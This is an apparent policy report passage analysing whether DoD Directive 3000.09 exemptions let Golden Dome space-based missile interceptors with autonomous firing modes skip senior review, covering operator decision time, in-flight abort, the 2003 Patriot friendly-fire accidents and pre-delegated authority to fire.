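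A weapon's distance from what it defends no longer automatically disqualifies it. The current text expressly allows the weapon to be elsewhere and sets no maximum distance. Under Scharre's reading of the 2012 version, an orbiting interceptor would have been disqualified because nobody can physically reach it to switch it off.

Both exemptions for supervised weapons also require an operator to supervise the interceptor, which may be impossible in a boost-phase engagement lasting two or three minutes. If so, neither exemption applies, whatever "local defense" means.

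### The case for a broad exemption

If supervision works, the remaining question is whether an interceptor that protects the United States provides "local defense" of "installations with personnel". The Directive defines neither "local defense" nor "installation", so a program office could argue that these terms cover the interceptor.

A defense of the whole United States defends thousands of installations with personnel, including air bases, missile fields and the Pentagon. Since 2023, the department has accepted that a weapon can defend an installation from somewhere else, and it chose not to set a limit in miles, so an opponent can no longer argue that "local" means the weapon has to be close by. "Local" must therefore describe the purpose of the defense, which is to protect particular places rather than hunt for enemy forces across a battlefield. An interceptor never attacks an enemy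 base or a column of troops. Horowitz himself explains the Phalanx's exemption by calling the weapon "purely defensive", and one could describe an interceptor the same way.

Guetlein's narrower mission for Golden Dome strengthens this argument, because a decapitation strike would target fairly few command sites, many of them military installations with people inside. A weapon that defends 20 such sites against a surprise attack resembles a Patriot battery more than one that defends a continent does.

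The reason for the exemption also seems to apply to orbiting interceptors. Automatic modes exist because some attacks arrive faster than a crew can respond, and a ship's crew may have less than a minute. An interceptor crew would face a similar problem with far more at stake, since the missile may carry a nuclear warhead. On this view, it would be odd for the Pentagon to allow automatic defense of ships but not of cities.

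The argument is right that distance alone no longer settles the question after the 2023 revision, and reading the old requirement back into the text would be a mistake. But the argument shows only that the interceptor may be far from the installation, not that the defense is local or that everything it protects is an installation.

### Why the narrow reading is more convincing

If defending a continent counts as local defense, it is hard to think of a defense that wouldn't, and the word "local" would add nothing. A more natural way to read it with the networked clause is that the protected place must be limited, but the weapon can be elsewhere. Under that reading, a launcher 20 miles from an air base would qualify, and a ship that fires to defend another ship might. An interceptor designed to protect the entire United States would not qualify, wherever it was.

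The location of the engagement also weighs against an exemption. A Phalanx or Patriot attacks a missile as it arrives. A space-based interceptor would hit its target above or near the country that launched it, perhaps 5,000 miles from the installation being defended. Even if "local" allowed a distant weapon, it would be a stretch to apply the word when the target and the collision are also on the other side of the world.

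Neither a city nor a country is an installation or a platform with people on board, the two things the exemption allows a weapon to defend. US law on military construction defines a military installation as a base, camp, post, station, yard, center or similar activity under a military department. The Directive uses "installation" without "military", so the word could perhaps include a nuclear power plant or a civilian airport, but it doesn't plausibly include a city such as Chicago. The Patriot batteries in Israel show that the military sometimes protects cities with weapons built to protect bases. They don't show that the Directive exempts this use, because they were used there 21 years before its first version. A Patriot battery that defended a city in automatic mode today might also fall outside the wording, although officials would probably be reluctant to read it that way.

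The exemption covers "static defense" of installations. Since the 2023 change, "static" more likely describes the defense of a fixed place than the weapon itself, so the word is a weak argument against exempting orbiting interceptors. If it did describe the weapon, a satellite that circles the Earth every 90 minutes or so couldn't qualify.

A harder problem is that nobody can tell early in the boost phase where a missile will land. A rocket starts by climbing almost straight up, and its range depends on its speed and direction when the motors stop. For a missile flying about 6,000 miles, each additional meter per second at burnout moves the impact point nearly four miles, according to a standard ballistic calculation. Late in its burn, a missile may gain 30 meters per second or more every second, which moves its predicted impact point more than 100 miles. The heading might show fairly soon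 that the missile is going toward North America rather than Japan, but the interceptor has to fire well before the motors stop, when nobody can tell whether the target is an air base or the city beside it.

A supporter of the exemption can reasonably reply that officials judge a weapon under the Directive by how the department intends to use it. They make that judgment before formal development and again before fielding, not for every shot, and the department's acquisition rules are supposed to require a document that records it. A weapon intended to defend bases therefore keeps its exemption even if one of the missiles it destroys was heading for an empty field, just as a Phalanx does when it shoots at a missile that would have missed.

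The intended-use test weakens the broad reading, however, because the government has announced what it intends. The January 2025 executive order calls for defense of the homeland, which includes cities, and Guetlein's narrower priority also concerns attacks "against the homeland". An office could try to divide the mission by claiming an exemption for the defense of installations and seeking senior approval for everything else. The Directive might allow that on paper, but the constellation would have to fire before anyone knew whether a given missile was aimed at an installation, so a commander who turned it on could not keep it within the exemption.

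The exemption might still cover interceptors with a different mission from the one Golden Dome's planners have described. Suppose the department intended a small constellation only to protect American aircraft carriers from anti-ship ballistic missiles during a war in the Pacific. A carrier is a platform with onboard personnel, and the current text allows networked defense of one. The defended area would be limited, and a missile launched from a known site toward an empty stretch of ocean would have few other likely targets. Whether the defense was local would still be in some doubt, but the department could reasonably claim the exemption.

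The purpose of the review also weighs against exempting orbiting interceptors. Exempt weapons avoid scrutiny by senior officials because they are familiar types whose mistakes usually have only local effects. An orbiting interceptor is new, and a mistaken shot could destroy another nuclear power's rocket. Horowitz offers a rule of thumb that autonomous weapons are easier to imagine working well in a "cleaner" environment, and space above a missile field may be cleaner than a city street. That could be a reason for reviewers to approve an interceptor, but it doesn't justify skipping the review.

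An interceptor with an autonomous mode for homeland defense should therefore go to senior review. Exempting it would require an unusually loose reading of both "local" and "installation", but no court or other outside body is likely to correct such a reading, because the Directive is an internal order.

### The flow chart omits "local defense"

The Directive's flow chart contains a second, shorter version of the exemption, which favors the broad reading. At one box, the reader decides whether the weapon is an "operator-supervised anti-materiel system" for defending platforms or installations with onboard personnel against time-critical or saturation attacks. The box omits the words "local defense" and "static" and does not mention networks.

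An official who used only the chart could skip the most difficult condition and find the others met, since the interceptor is meant to destroy equipment, the attack is time-critical, and the country has installations with people in them. Even under the chart, a city is not an installation, so the omission weakens the narrow reading but does not defeat it. However, a busy program office may well start with the chart, which Scharre called "very helpful" and Kahn expected to demystify the process inside the department.

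When the Directive's full text and its chart conflict, the text should govern. The paragraph that requires senior approval exempts uses that fall "within the policies in Paragraphs 1.2.d.(1) through 1.2.d.(4)", and the duties of combatant commanders refer to the same paragraphs. None of these provisions exempts weapons that pass the chart. The Directive also describes the chart as an aid rather than a rule, since the chart "illustrates" the review process and "can help determine" whether a weapon needs review.

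The chart also shortens other conditions. For example, its box on uncrewed vehicles leaves out the requirement that they be "operationally deployed". These cuts seem meant to fit long sentences into small boxes, not to change the policy.

The drafters probably did not consider "for local defense" redundant, even though the chart omits it and the same official approved both the chart and the text on the same day. In 2023 they replaced "human-supervised" with "operator-supervised", changed the wording on targets and rewrote the lists of what a weapon may defend. They could easily have deleted "for local defense" from the same sentence, but they kept it.

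The update that the White House ordered in June 2026 could settle the matter by defining "local defense." Just Security urged the Pentagon to use the update to explain how its terms apply to current systems, and warned that autonomy may come to reside in a network of platforms instead of a single weapon. "Local defense" is a good example of a term that needs explaining, because it made sense for one gun on one ship but is unclear when sensors, software and interceptors are spread around the planet.

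### Interceptors that defend satellites

The exemption for uncrewed vehicles might also let some interceptors skip senior review, even if they chose their own targets. Satellites carry no crew, so the exemption could cover interceptors assigned to protect other spacecraft or each other. An enemy planning a missile attack might try to destroy the interceptors and warning satellites first, and Defense One reported that a Pentagon briefing deck for Golden Dome included ideas for defensive satellites.

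Satellites probably count as "vehicles" under this exemption, though the Directive doesn't define the word. Engineers and the Space Force routinely call satellites space vehicles, and nothing in the exemption limits it to land, sea or air. A satellite that controllers command from the ground, or that steers itself, is also reasonably close to "remotely piloted or autonomous". Some doubt remains because the glossary mentions a "space platform" when it defines remotely operated platforms, which shows that the drafters had spacecraft in mind. They could have written "platforms" in this exemption too, but chose "vehicles and/or vessels", so they may have been thinking of drones and uncrewed boats.

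The satellite under protection must also be operationally deployed. A working missile-warning satellite or an interceptor on alert would qualify, but a prototype on a test flight would not. The target must be equipment, and both anti-satellite missiles and hostile satellites meet that requirement. The weapon must still be operator-supervised. Supervision could be easier than in boost-phase defense if the threat is a hostile satellite, which may take hours or days to approach, but not if it is an anti-satellite missile that reaches low orbit within minutes.

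The exemption has no other conditions, so a weapon that defends a satellite, unlike one that defends an Army base, can be anywhere and can respond to an attack that isn't urgent. The department could therefore field an autonomous anti-satellite weapon without senior review if operators supervised it and it was intended to protect American spacecraft. It's unclear whether anyone planned this result.

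Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, pointed out the general problem in 2023. "The word 'defending' is doing a ton of work," he told Breaking Defense. He gave the example of a robot dog carrying supplies in enemy territory. It could carry an autonomous cannon to defend itself from attack, and if it wandered near an enemy tank formation, it could start fighting.

The same reasoning is tempting in orbit. An interceptor constellation passes over hostile missile fields many times a day. An anti-satellite missile may use the same kind of booster as a ballistic missile, as China's is thought to have done in its 2007 test. For the first minute or so, the defender might not know whether a rising missile is headed for a satellite or the United States. That uncertainty, which also makes it hard to confine interceptors to defending bases, would give the commander an excuse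 to shoot at any rising missile and call it defense of the constellation.

That argument is mistaken because the exemption depends on what the Pentagon intends the weapon to do, not on how a commander can describe one shot. The exemption covers the interceptors' use in defending satellites, if the Pentagon intends that use, but it doesn't cover a second intended use, stopping warheads from reaching American cities, which has nothing to do with uncrewed vehicles. Otherwise the exemption would apply to any weapon near a drone, and the Pentagon could avoid the conditions on defending people by placing a drone next to the base.

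An exemption for satellite defense also doesn't permit use for homeland defense. An exempt weapon has gone through ordinary acquisition procedures, so it has no senior approval that could extend to another mission. If the department later modified the interceptor for homeland defense, the modified weapon would need review unless the new use was itself exempt. Even if the satellite and its software were unchanged, commanders would need specific approval to use the weapon outside the exemptions.

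A program could develop, test and field an autonomous firing mode for satellite defense before any senior reviewer had examined it. By the time officials proposed using the mode for homeland defense, the government would already have paid for the software and put the weapons in orbit, and reviewers would be under pressure to accept both. The Directive would still let them refuse, but they would have less influence over the design than at the start.

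### What the Pentagon has disclosed about classification

The Pentagon has not publicly said whether the space-based interceptors are semi-autonomous, operator-supervised or autonomous, or which exemption, if any, covers them. It has also said little about how it classifies weapons outside Golden Dome. According to Human Rights Watch, an unnamed Defense Department civilian told advocacy groups in January 2023 that officials were "constantly having conversations" about which weapons fall under the Directive, but declined to comment on individual systems. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the Directive to specific weapons.

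Remarks about Golden Dome suggest different answers to whether its interceptors would be semi-autonomous or autonomous weapons. In Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* (2026), a Golden Dome official said that AI would help to "rapidly present options to decision-makers". That suggests a semi-autonomous weapon, which would need no exemption for supervised defense, but the official was describing what AI would do with large amounts of data, not who would authorize an interceptor to fire. Sherman reported Lisa Porter's view that Golden Dome needs fully autonomous command and control. That suggests an autonomous weapon, but Porter was not describing a decision by the program.

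The Pentagon may eventually determine in writing whether an exemption covers orbiting interceptors. The Directive makes the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment responsible for ensuring that acquisition guidance requires a written determination whenever a program relies on an exemption. Scharre compares this to adding a box that programs have to check, so that weapons don't slip past the review unnoticed. The Pentagon doesn't have to publish the determination, so the public might not find out if the Golden Dome office decided that defending the United States was local defense.

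## Whether an operator can supervise a boost-phase engagement

An interceptor that selects its own targets qualifies for the exemptions for supervised defenses only if operators can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The quoted Department of Defense definition gives neither a time limit in seconds nor a threshold for unacceptable damage.

The word "levels" implies that some damage is tolerable. A Phalanx crew that switches off its gun after one mistaken burst may well have acted in time. An orbiting interceptor's first mistake could be to hit a Russian or Chinese space rocket during a crisis, and switching off the constellation afterward would only prevent further mistakes. An operator therefore needs a way to stop each engagement, either by vetoing the shot before the interceptor fires or by aborting it in flight.

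### How many seconds an operator would have

The time for a veto is whatever the other steps leave over from the missile's burn:

decision time = burn time − detection and tracking − communication delay − interceptor flight time

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) supplies most of the figures for two North Korean missiles, the liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 and the solid-fuel Hwasong-18. Satellites would detect the Hwasong-15 with confidence about 45 seconds after launch, and computers would need another 20 seconds to work out where to send an interceptor. For the Hwasong-18, the same steps would take 30 and 15 seconds. The interceptor has to arrive a few seconds before the missile's motors burn out, because in the last seconds of the burn the warhead may already be moving fast enough to reach the United States.

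| Seconds | Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) |
|---|---|---|
| Burn time | 289 | 170 |
| Latest useful intercept | 285 | 165 |
| Detection and tracking | −65 | −45 |
| Communication delay (assumed) | −5 | −5 |
| Interceptor flight | −190 | −90 |
| Decision time | 25 | 25 |

The five seconds for communication are an assumption. Radio signals would cover the distance in well under a second, so most of the five seconds is for relays and processing. The flight times are the longest possible in a constellation that sets aside 30 seconds of decision time between the firing solution and the shot. Without that decision time, an interceptor could fly for 220 seconds against the Hwasong-15 or 120 against the Hwasong-18. The study describes such interceptors as "fired almost automatically".

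The Pentagon can therefore give operators more time to decide by buying more interceptors. An interceptor that starts 30 seconds later, at about 2.5 miles per second, loses about 75 miles of reach, so the constellation needs more of them to cover the same ground. The society estimates that stopping ten Hwasong-15s launched together would take about 4,000 interceptors with no decision time and 5,500 with 30 seconds. At the study's prices, the extra 1,500 would cost very roughly $27 billion to $49 billion, although the study notes that cheaper launches could cut such figures by a factor of ten or more. The same delay adds many more interceptors against solid-fuel missiles, because each interceptor's reach is already short. For ten Hwasong-18s, the estimate rises from 16,000 to 36,000.

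A constellation may give operators time against one missile but not another. If the nearest interceptor is 190 seconds away, it is close enough for the Hwasong-15 but would reach the Hwasong-18's last useful intercept point more than a minute late. Sometimes a closer interceptor will be overhead, and the operator will have longer than the table shows. But the Directive's definition concerns what the design provides, and a designer can't count on a closer interceptor being there.

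The table also assumes that the interceptors don't have to defend Alaska or cities in the northern United States. To protect Alaska, they would have to hit the Hwasong-15 within 260 seconds of launch and the Hwasong-18 within 145, leaving no decision time for the first and five seconds for the second. Other missiles may burn out sooner. *The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026) puts the boost phase at two to five minutes. If sensors tracked a missile with a two-minute boost phase as quickly as a Hwasong-18, 75 seconds would remain for communication, decision and interceptor flight combined.

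In *Boost-Phase Missile Defense*, Williams and Dahlgren (2022) expect that improved infrared sensors and image processing might shorten detection, and they model delays as short as 30 seconds. A firing solution 30 seconds after launch would free 35 seconds against the Hwasong-15 and 15 against the Hwasong-18. Program managers could give those seconds to the operator or use them to buy fewer satellites, and the Directive does not specify which.

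The physicists use "decision time" for any extra time after the first estimate of a missile's path, and a person would not necessarily spend it deliberating. The system could use it to check whether the object is an intercontinental missile, some other rocket or a decoy, and whether its own sensors are working properly. The American Physical Society's *Technical information regarding the ICBM intercept calculations* (2025) suggests that a defense might typically want about 30 seconds for this, to improve its chance of a hit. Software would do much of that work, and an operator who waited for the results would have only the last few seconds to act on them.

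### Vetoing a shot and aborting one in flight

If the operator can veto a launch but doesn't have to approve it, the interceptor still fires when the operator freezes or looks away. But waiting ten seconds for a veto delays the interceptor by ten seconds, just as waiting ten seconds for approval would.

The operator would have far more time to decide if the interceptor could be aborted in flight. It could launch as soon as the computers had a firing solution, and the operator could decide while it flew. That might allow up to 220 seconds against a Hwasong-15 and up to 120 against a Hwasong-18, less a few seconds for the abort order to arrive and take effect. The operator would also have better information, since continued tracking narrows down where the missile is going. An interceptor that started closer would have a shorter flight, but designers could delay its launch by the time saved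 and let the operator use the delay to decide.

A late abort is not very demanding physically. The society's baseline kill vehicle can accelerate sideways at 15 g, or 15 times the acceleration of gravity, so it could move 100 meters off course in a little over a second, enough to miss a missile about 20 meters long. The last moment for an abort therefore depends mainly on the radio link and the person using it.

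The communications link is the harder engineering problem. It has to reach an interceptor that is accelerating away from its satellite, possibly through enemy jamming. It also has to reject forged orders, because an enemy who could send a false abort could disable the defense. Designers may want a link anyway, because the exact intercept point is usually unknown when a boost-phase interceptor fires. The Kinetic Energy Interceptor, a ground-based program that the Pentagon canceled in 2009, was to receive continuous updates in flight. A channel that carries new target data could also carry an abort order.

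The kill vehicle must then respond safely. If it turns away from the missile but its seeker stays on, it could find something else to hit. The design also needs a rule for what the kill vehicle does if it loses the link, which involves the same trade-off between supervision and vulnerability to jamming as before the interceptor fires.

Aborting an intercept uses up an interceptor and leaves a gap in coverage for about 200 seconds, until other satellites move into place. Firing before deciding whether to complete the intercept could also alarm the country that launched the rocket, whose sensors might detect interceptors heading for it before anyone called them off. Commanders might accept these drawbacks during a war, but they would be reluctant to send interceptors toward every unexplained launch in peacetime.

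A reliable way to abort in flight is the best way for an orbiting interceptor to qualify formally as operator-supervised, because it gives a person two or three minutes of improving information and a real opportunity to intervene. Experience with Patriot, which also lets operators abort a missile in flight, suggests that people may not use that opportunity.

### The Patriot accidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had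 lost power without alerting the aircrew. The battery then fired in self-defense.

According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British board of inquiry found that Patriot crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on recognizing false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The battery's own communications equipment also hadn't arrived from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider picture of aircraft around them.

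After that accident, commanders tried to put a person back in control. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017) describes how units left the system in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready. Hawley is an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and helped the Army study the accidents.

The new step failed in early April. Electromagnetic interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile, and the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Its missile turned on its seeker near the predicted intercept point, detected no ballistic missile, and hit a Navy F/A-18 that happened to be there. *Investigation Finds U.S.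 Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that US Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command center had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile.

Patriot had an abort function, but nobody used it to stop the missile after launch. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer on the ground that there had been enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, in an organization that believed the system was reliable.

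The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reached a similar conclusion about the system as a whole. Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", and its operators had learned to trust the software. The board thought this design suited a heavy missile attack but not the war in Iraq, where Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. It recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. The board still judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. All nine engagements probably succeeded, and none of the missiles caused damage.

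An interceptor crew would have some advantages over these operators. Few objects look like an intercontinental missile under thrust, and no friendly aircraft would crowd the area. But harmless launches would greatly outnumber attacks. More than 200 space rockets are launched each year, and there has never been an intercontinental nuclear attack. Almost every alarm an operator saw during a career would be a test, a space launch or a fault, so it would be hard to learn what a real attack looks like.

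Long quiet periods also make it harder for operators to stay attentive. An Army general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at watching an automated system for long periods and then stepping in at the right moment. More automation often requires more training, because the operator has to understand the software well enough to recognize when it is wrong. In his view, a supervised system becomes fully automatic when its crew is inadequately trained.

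Even so, Hawley does not oppose automatic missile defense. He thinks a large salvo could overwhelm crews who supervise too closely. Patriot inherited its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Hawley considers near-autonomy entirely appropriate for that mission, and thinks the Army went wrong by copying it into a more ambiguous environment. In a massive attack, a boost-phase interceptor's situation would resemble Safeguard's, but a single unexplained launch in a crisis is closer to the kind of ambiguity that defeated the Patriot crews.

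The accidents also suggest that a working abort button may not be enough for supervision as the Directive defines it. The definition requires a weapon "designed to provide operators with the ability" to intervene, including when the weapon system fails, and the glossary counts "faulty human-machine interaction" as a cause of failure. The F/A-18 accident was a failure of this kind. The definition doesn't require operators to notice every mistake, but if they can't tell what mode an interceptor is in, or what their own order will do, the button gives them little ability to intervene.

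### The proposal for a five-second minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed in 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the minimum for operational need but would have to notify Congress, and the rule would exclude defensive systems that must fire without delay. The group worries that a person with less time merely approves the machine's choice.

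The number comes partly from research on drivers taking back control from automated cars. According to ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, people with less than about three seconds can't form even a minimal picture of what is happening. Their understanding improves with more time, but more slowly after about seven seconds. ARI chose a number between those two times. For an upper limit, it cites research on telling friends from enemies in combat, which found that people did noticeably worse when position updates were delayed by about ten seconds.

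This is reasonable evidence that one second is too little, but weaker evidence that five seconds is enough. A driver looks up at a kind of scene they know from years of practice, whereas an interceptor operator would look at symbols for an event no one has ever seen. The operator would also have to consider whether the launch is a test, whether it matches an announced space flight and whether the sensors are working. The 30 seconds that the physicists allow for such checks is probably a better guide to the time needed. The second study concerns stale data rather than time to think, so it doesn't show that operators do worse when they have longer to decide.

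ARI's use of the Tornado accident is also shaky. It says the operator had less than ten seconds from detection to impact and cites Hawley, whose paper gives no such figure. The British inquiry estimated about a minute. ARI concedes that the accident doesn't prove five seconds would have saved the aircraft, and the inquiry's estimate strengthens that point. By that estimate, the Patriot crew had about 12 times ARI's five-second minimum and still fired, because their training, display and rules all favored firing. ARI itself says that operators need training, good displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine, as well as time.

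The proposal would probably not cover space-based interceptors. ARI's examples of excluded weapons include systems that shoot down rockets and mortar shells, and "other inbound intercepts", because it reasons that physics sets the time available. Intercepting a ballistic missile headed for the United States seems to belong in that group. But a rough calculation from the American Physical Society's figures suggests that a five-second minimum would enlarge a constellation by only about 5 percent against the Hwasong-15 and about 11 percent against the Hwasong-18. Congress could therefore apply the minimum to orbiting interceptors without making them useless, at least if an operator had only one missile to consider.

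Supervision is harder when several missiles launch at once. At five seconds each, one operator would need 50 seconds to consider ten missiles, twice the decision time in the table. An attack with 200 missiles would require about 40 operators working in parallel, each seeing and judging only part of the attack. One operator could instead approve intercepting the whole salvo, but would then be judging whether an attack is under way, not whether each object belongs to it.

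### Permission to fire given in advance

A boost-phase engagement is too short for anyone to call the White House for permission to fire. The National Research Council's *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) concluded that "the on-site commander must have authorization from the National Command Authority" (the president and the secretary of defense) to fire immediately after sensors detect a threatening missile. The council was writing about interceptors on land and at sea, but its reason, the short engagement time, applies equally in orbit.

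Its account of the Kinetic Energy Interceptor shows how such pre-delegated authority would work. A higher headquarters would give the battery commander rules of engagement. When the military expected combat, those rules would have to include "Weapons Free", meaning permission to fire. After a missile launch, satellites would report directly to the battery, whose command system would evaluate the missile, classify it and fire.

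Pre-delegation doesn't by itself make a weapon autonomous. If the president authorizes a general to fire and the general selects each missile, a person still chooses the targets, and the general gains the 25 seconds that the president would otherwise have used. Authority passes to software only if the general then enables a mode in which the interceptors choose their own targets. An orbiting constellation makes this step tempting because there is no on-site commander to observe the sky directly, only a person at a distant console with the same data as the computer.

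Withholding authority to fire also carries risks. After the F/A-18 accident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley writes that ballistic missile engagements are often too short for such a request, so the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more Iraqi ballistic missiles came, so the restriction was never tested.

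Whether advance permission satisfies the Directive depends on its general standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The text gives some support for counting judgment made in advance. When senior officials review a weapon's design, they must check for that judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon", and planning happens before an attack. The Directive's limits on the time and area of an engagement would also be pointless if a commander's earlier decisions didn't count.

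A careful commander could exercise considerable judgment in setting those limits. The rules of engagement could allow automatic fire only against missiles launched from certain North Korean bases, and only at the highest alert level. They could exclude zones where Russia or China launches rockets, and any launch that a government has announced. The enabling order could expire after six hours. Officials would write these rules with legal advice, test them in exercises and debate them at length. The rules might well reflect better judgment than a frightened operator could exercise in 25 seconds. The decision by the Patriot crew in Kuwait, who had a minute to make it, is some evidence for this.

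The objection to relying on preset rules is that they can't account for the circumstances of a particular launch. A rocket launched from a listed base during an alert might still be a test, a satellite launch or an attack on someone else. A person might know something that nobody considered when writing the rules, such as a message from Pyongyang ten minutes earlier or a faulty satellite that has been producing false tracks all week.

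The Tornado accident supports this reply at least as strongly as it supports the case for advance rules. The British inquiry blamed several decisions officials made long before the engagement. They had programmed Patriot with very broad criteria, based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the known threat from Iraq. The rules of engagement weren't robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that met those criteria. The crew followed the self-defense rules, and two airmen died. The crew's training made them unlikely to correct the earlier mistakes during the engagement.

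Keeping the order revocable would meet part of the objection to advance authorization. An officer who learned of a message from Pyongyang or a satellite malfunction could then disable the automatic mode before the next launch. A person would still be judging the situation continuously, even if no one judged each shot. This works for facts that come to light minutes before a launch, but not for those that only the launch reveals, such as an unexpected direction of flight, unless the rules already cover them or someone can abort the interceptor in flight.

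The most plausible reading is that advance judgment can meet the Directive's standard when the authorization is narrow, recent and easy to withdraw. An order covering a few missile fields during a war, which a commander renews every few hours, leaves a person responsible for a fairly specific use of force. A standing order to attack any large rocket that rises from a hostile country does not, because its author can't foresee the circumstances in which the interceptors would fire. Between those cases the word "appropriate" leaves officials a lot of discretion. (The 1987 statute, which calls for an affirmative human decision, is a separate test.)

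The interceptor would be operator-supervised only if someone at a console had the time and means to stop a shot. Rules and orders approved in advance, however good, don't meet that requirement by themselves. Without a usable veto or abort, a program that relied on advance authorization might satisfy the human-judgment standard and still need senior review.

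## What senior review would check, and what is required without it

Three officials must approve an interceptor program that needs senior review, once before formal development and again before fielding, and any one of them can stop it. They must verify seven items at the first stage and another seven at the second. An exempt interceptor has to meet most of the same standards, but nobody outside the ordinary acquisition process has to confirm that it does.

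### The officials and the working group

The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Programs send their requests to the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, and the Pentagon's General Counsel coordinates on whether the weapon is lawful.

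The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group supports the reviewers. Its members represent the three under secretaries, the General Counsel, the department's chief AI officer, the operational test office and four parts of the Joint Staff (strategy, communications and cyber, force structure, and the Chairman's lawyers). Every member must be a federal employee or on active duty, which excludes employees of the companies that build the weapons. Neither the Space Force nor the Golden Dome office has its own representative.

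A military service can ask the group whether a weapon needs review and what problems the reviewers are likely to raise, but the Directive doesn't require anyone to ask. A program office confident that its interceptor is exempt could finish the weapon without the group ever discussing it.

### Whether the interceptors have reached the first review

The first approval has to come before "formal development" begins. For a major defense acquisition program, the Department of Defense defines that start as Milestone B, the decision to move from maturing the technology to engineering a product for manufacture. For any other program, formal development begins after the preliminary design review that ends the technology maturation phase. At that review, engineers show that the design can meet its requirements before they work out the details.

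On cost alone, the interceptors look like a major program. According to *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025), the law requires independent test oversight at $525 million for research and development, in 2020 dollars, or $3 billion for procurement. The prototype agreements could reach $3.2 billion before the Space Force buys any operational interceptors. But a large budget doesn't guarantee a Milestone B, because the department can buy weapons through faster processes that skip it. The Space Force is running the interceptors as a prototype competition, so the preliminary design review is probably the event that matters.

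It isn't clear whether any team has held a preliminary design review that counts. *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* (Jamison, 2026) lists Anduril, Booz Allen Hamilton, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon among the competitors, and none of them seems to have announced one. Guetlein described the first milestone as settling the design, which sounds a lot like a preliminary design review. Any team that flies in 2027 will need a design well past the preliminary stage.

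The counterargument is that a contest among 12 designs is a normal way to mature a technology, and formal development starts only when that phase ends. A company can review the design of a demonstrator long before it has designed the weapon. Congress laid out a similar sequence in 2017, when it ordered a plan for a space-based intercept layer. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* still reproduces the text. Contractors were to define their demonstrations "to a preliminary design review level". The government would then pick two of them for a technology development phase, which might include shooting at a live boosting missile in 2022. That contest never took place, but Congress evidently expected design reviews of demonstrators while the technology was still immature.

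The interceptors have therefore probably not reached the first review. That conclusion depends heavily on which phase the program office considers the program to be in, and a prototype agreement need not have a phase called technology maturation. Federal law also lets the Pentagon give a company with a successful prototype a production contract without another competition, so an office could go from prototype to production with no obvious point at which to ask permission. It would make sense to ask before the Space Force chooses which designs to finish, because reviewers could still require an abort link or a different way of selecting targets without seriously delaying the program.

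### When a prototype counts as fielded

It is harder to avoid the second approval by calling a weapon a prototype. The Department of Defense defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, or putting it into such use, "regardless of the acquisition approach employed". The definition expressly includes prototyping efforts but excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

This matters more for satellites than for most prototypes because a test interceptor may stay in orbit with fuel on board, while a prototype tank goes back to the proving ground. Suppose 50 prototypes are in orbit in 2028 when North Korea moves a missile to its launch pad. A commander would want them on alert. The Pentagon reportedly did something similar in 2006, when it switched its ground-based interceptors from test to operational mode as North Korea prepared a launch.

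Putting the 50 prototypes on alert would count as fielding them, even if nobody fired one, because the definition includes making a weapon available. If the prototypes could choose their own targets and no exemption applied, the three officials would have to approve the fielding first, or the Deputy Secretary would have to waive the review. The Directive requires this approval before fielding even if the prototypes never entered formal development.

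### What the reviewers have to verify

Reviewers first examine the program's design and plans. By the second review, the program must have test results, trained crews and working controls.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations with the actual controls, doctrine and training confirm it |
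| Time and area | Engagements stay within intended limits, or the weapon stops or asks an operator | No separate item |
| Non-targets | The design and planned use account for the risk | No separate item |
| Failure and interference | The design minimizes both | Safeguards work, and someone monitors for changes |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions and show rapid reprogramming |
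| Training and controls | No separate item | Crews understand the system and can turn functions on and off |
| AI principles, if the weapon uses AI | Plans exist | Planned use is consistent with them |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

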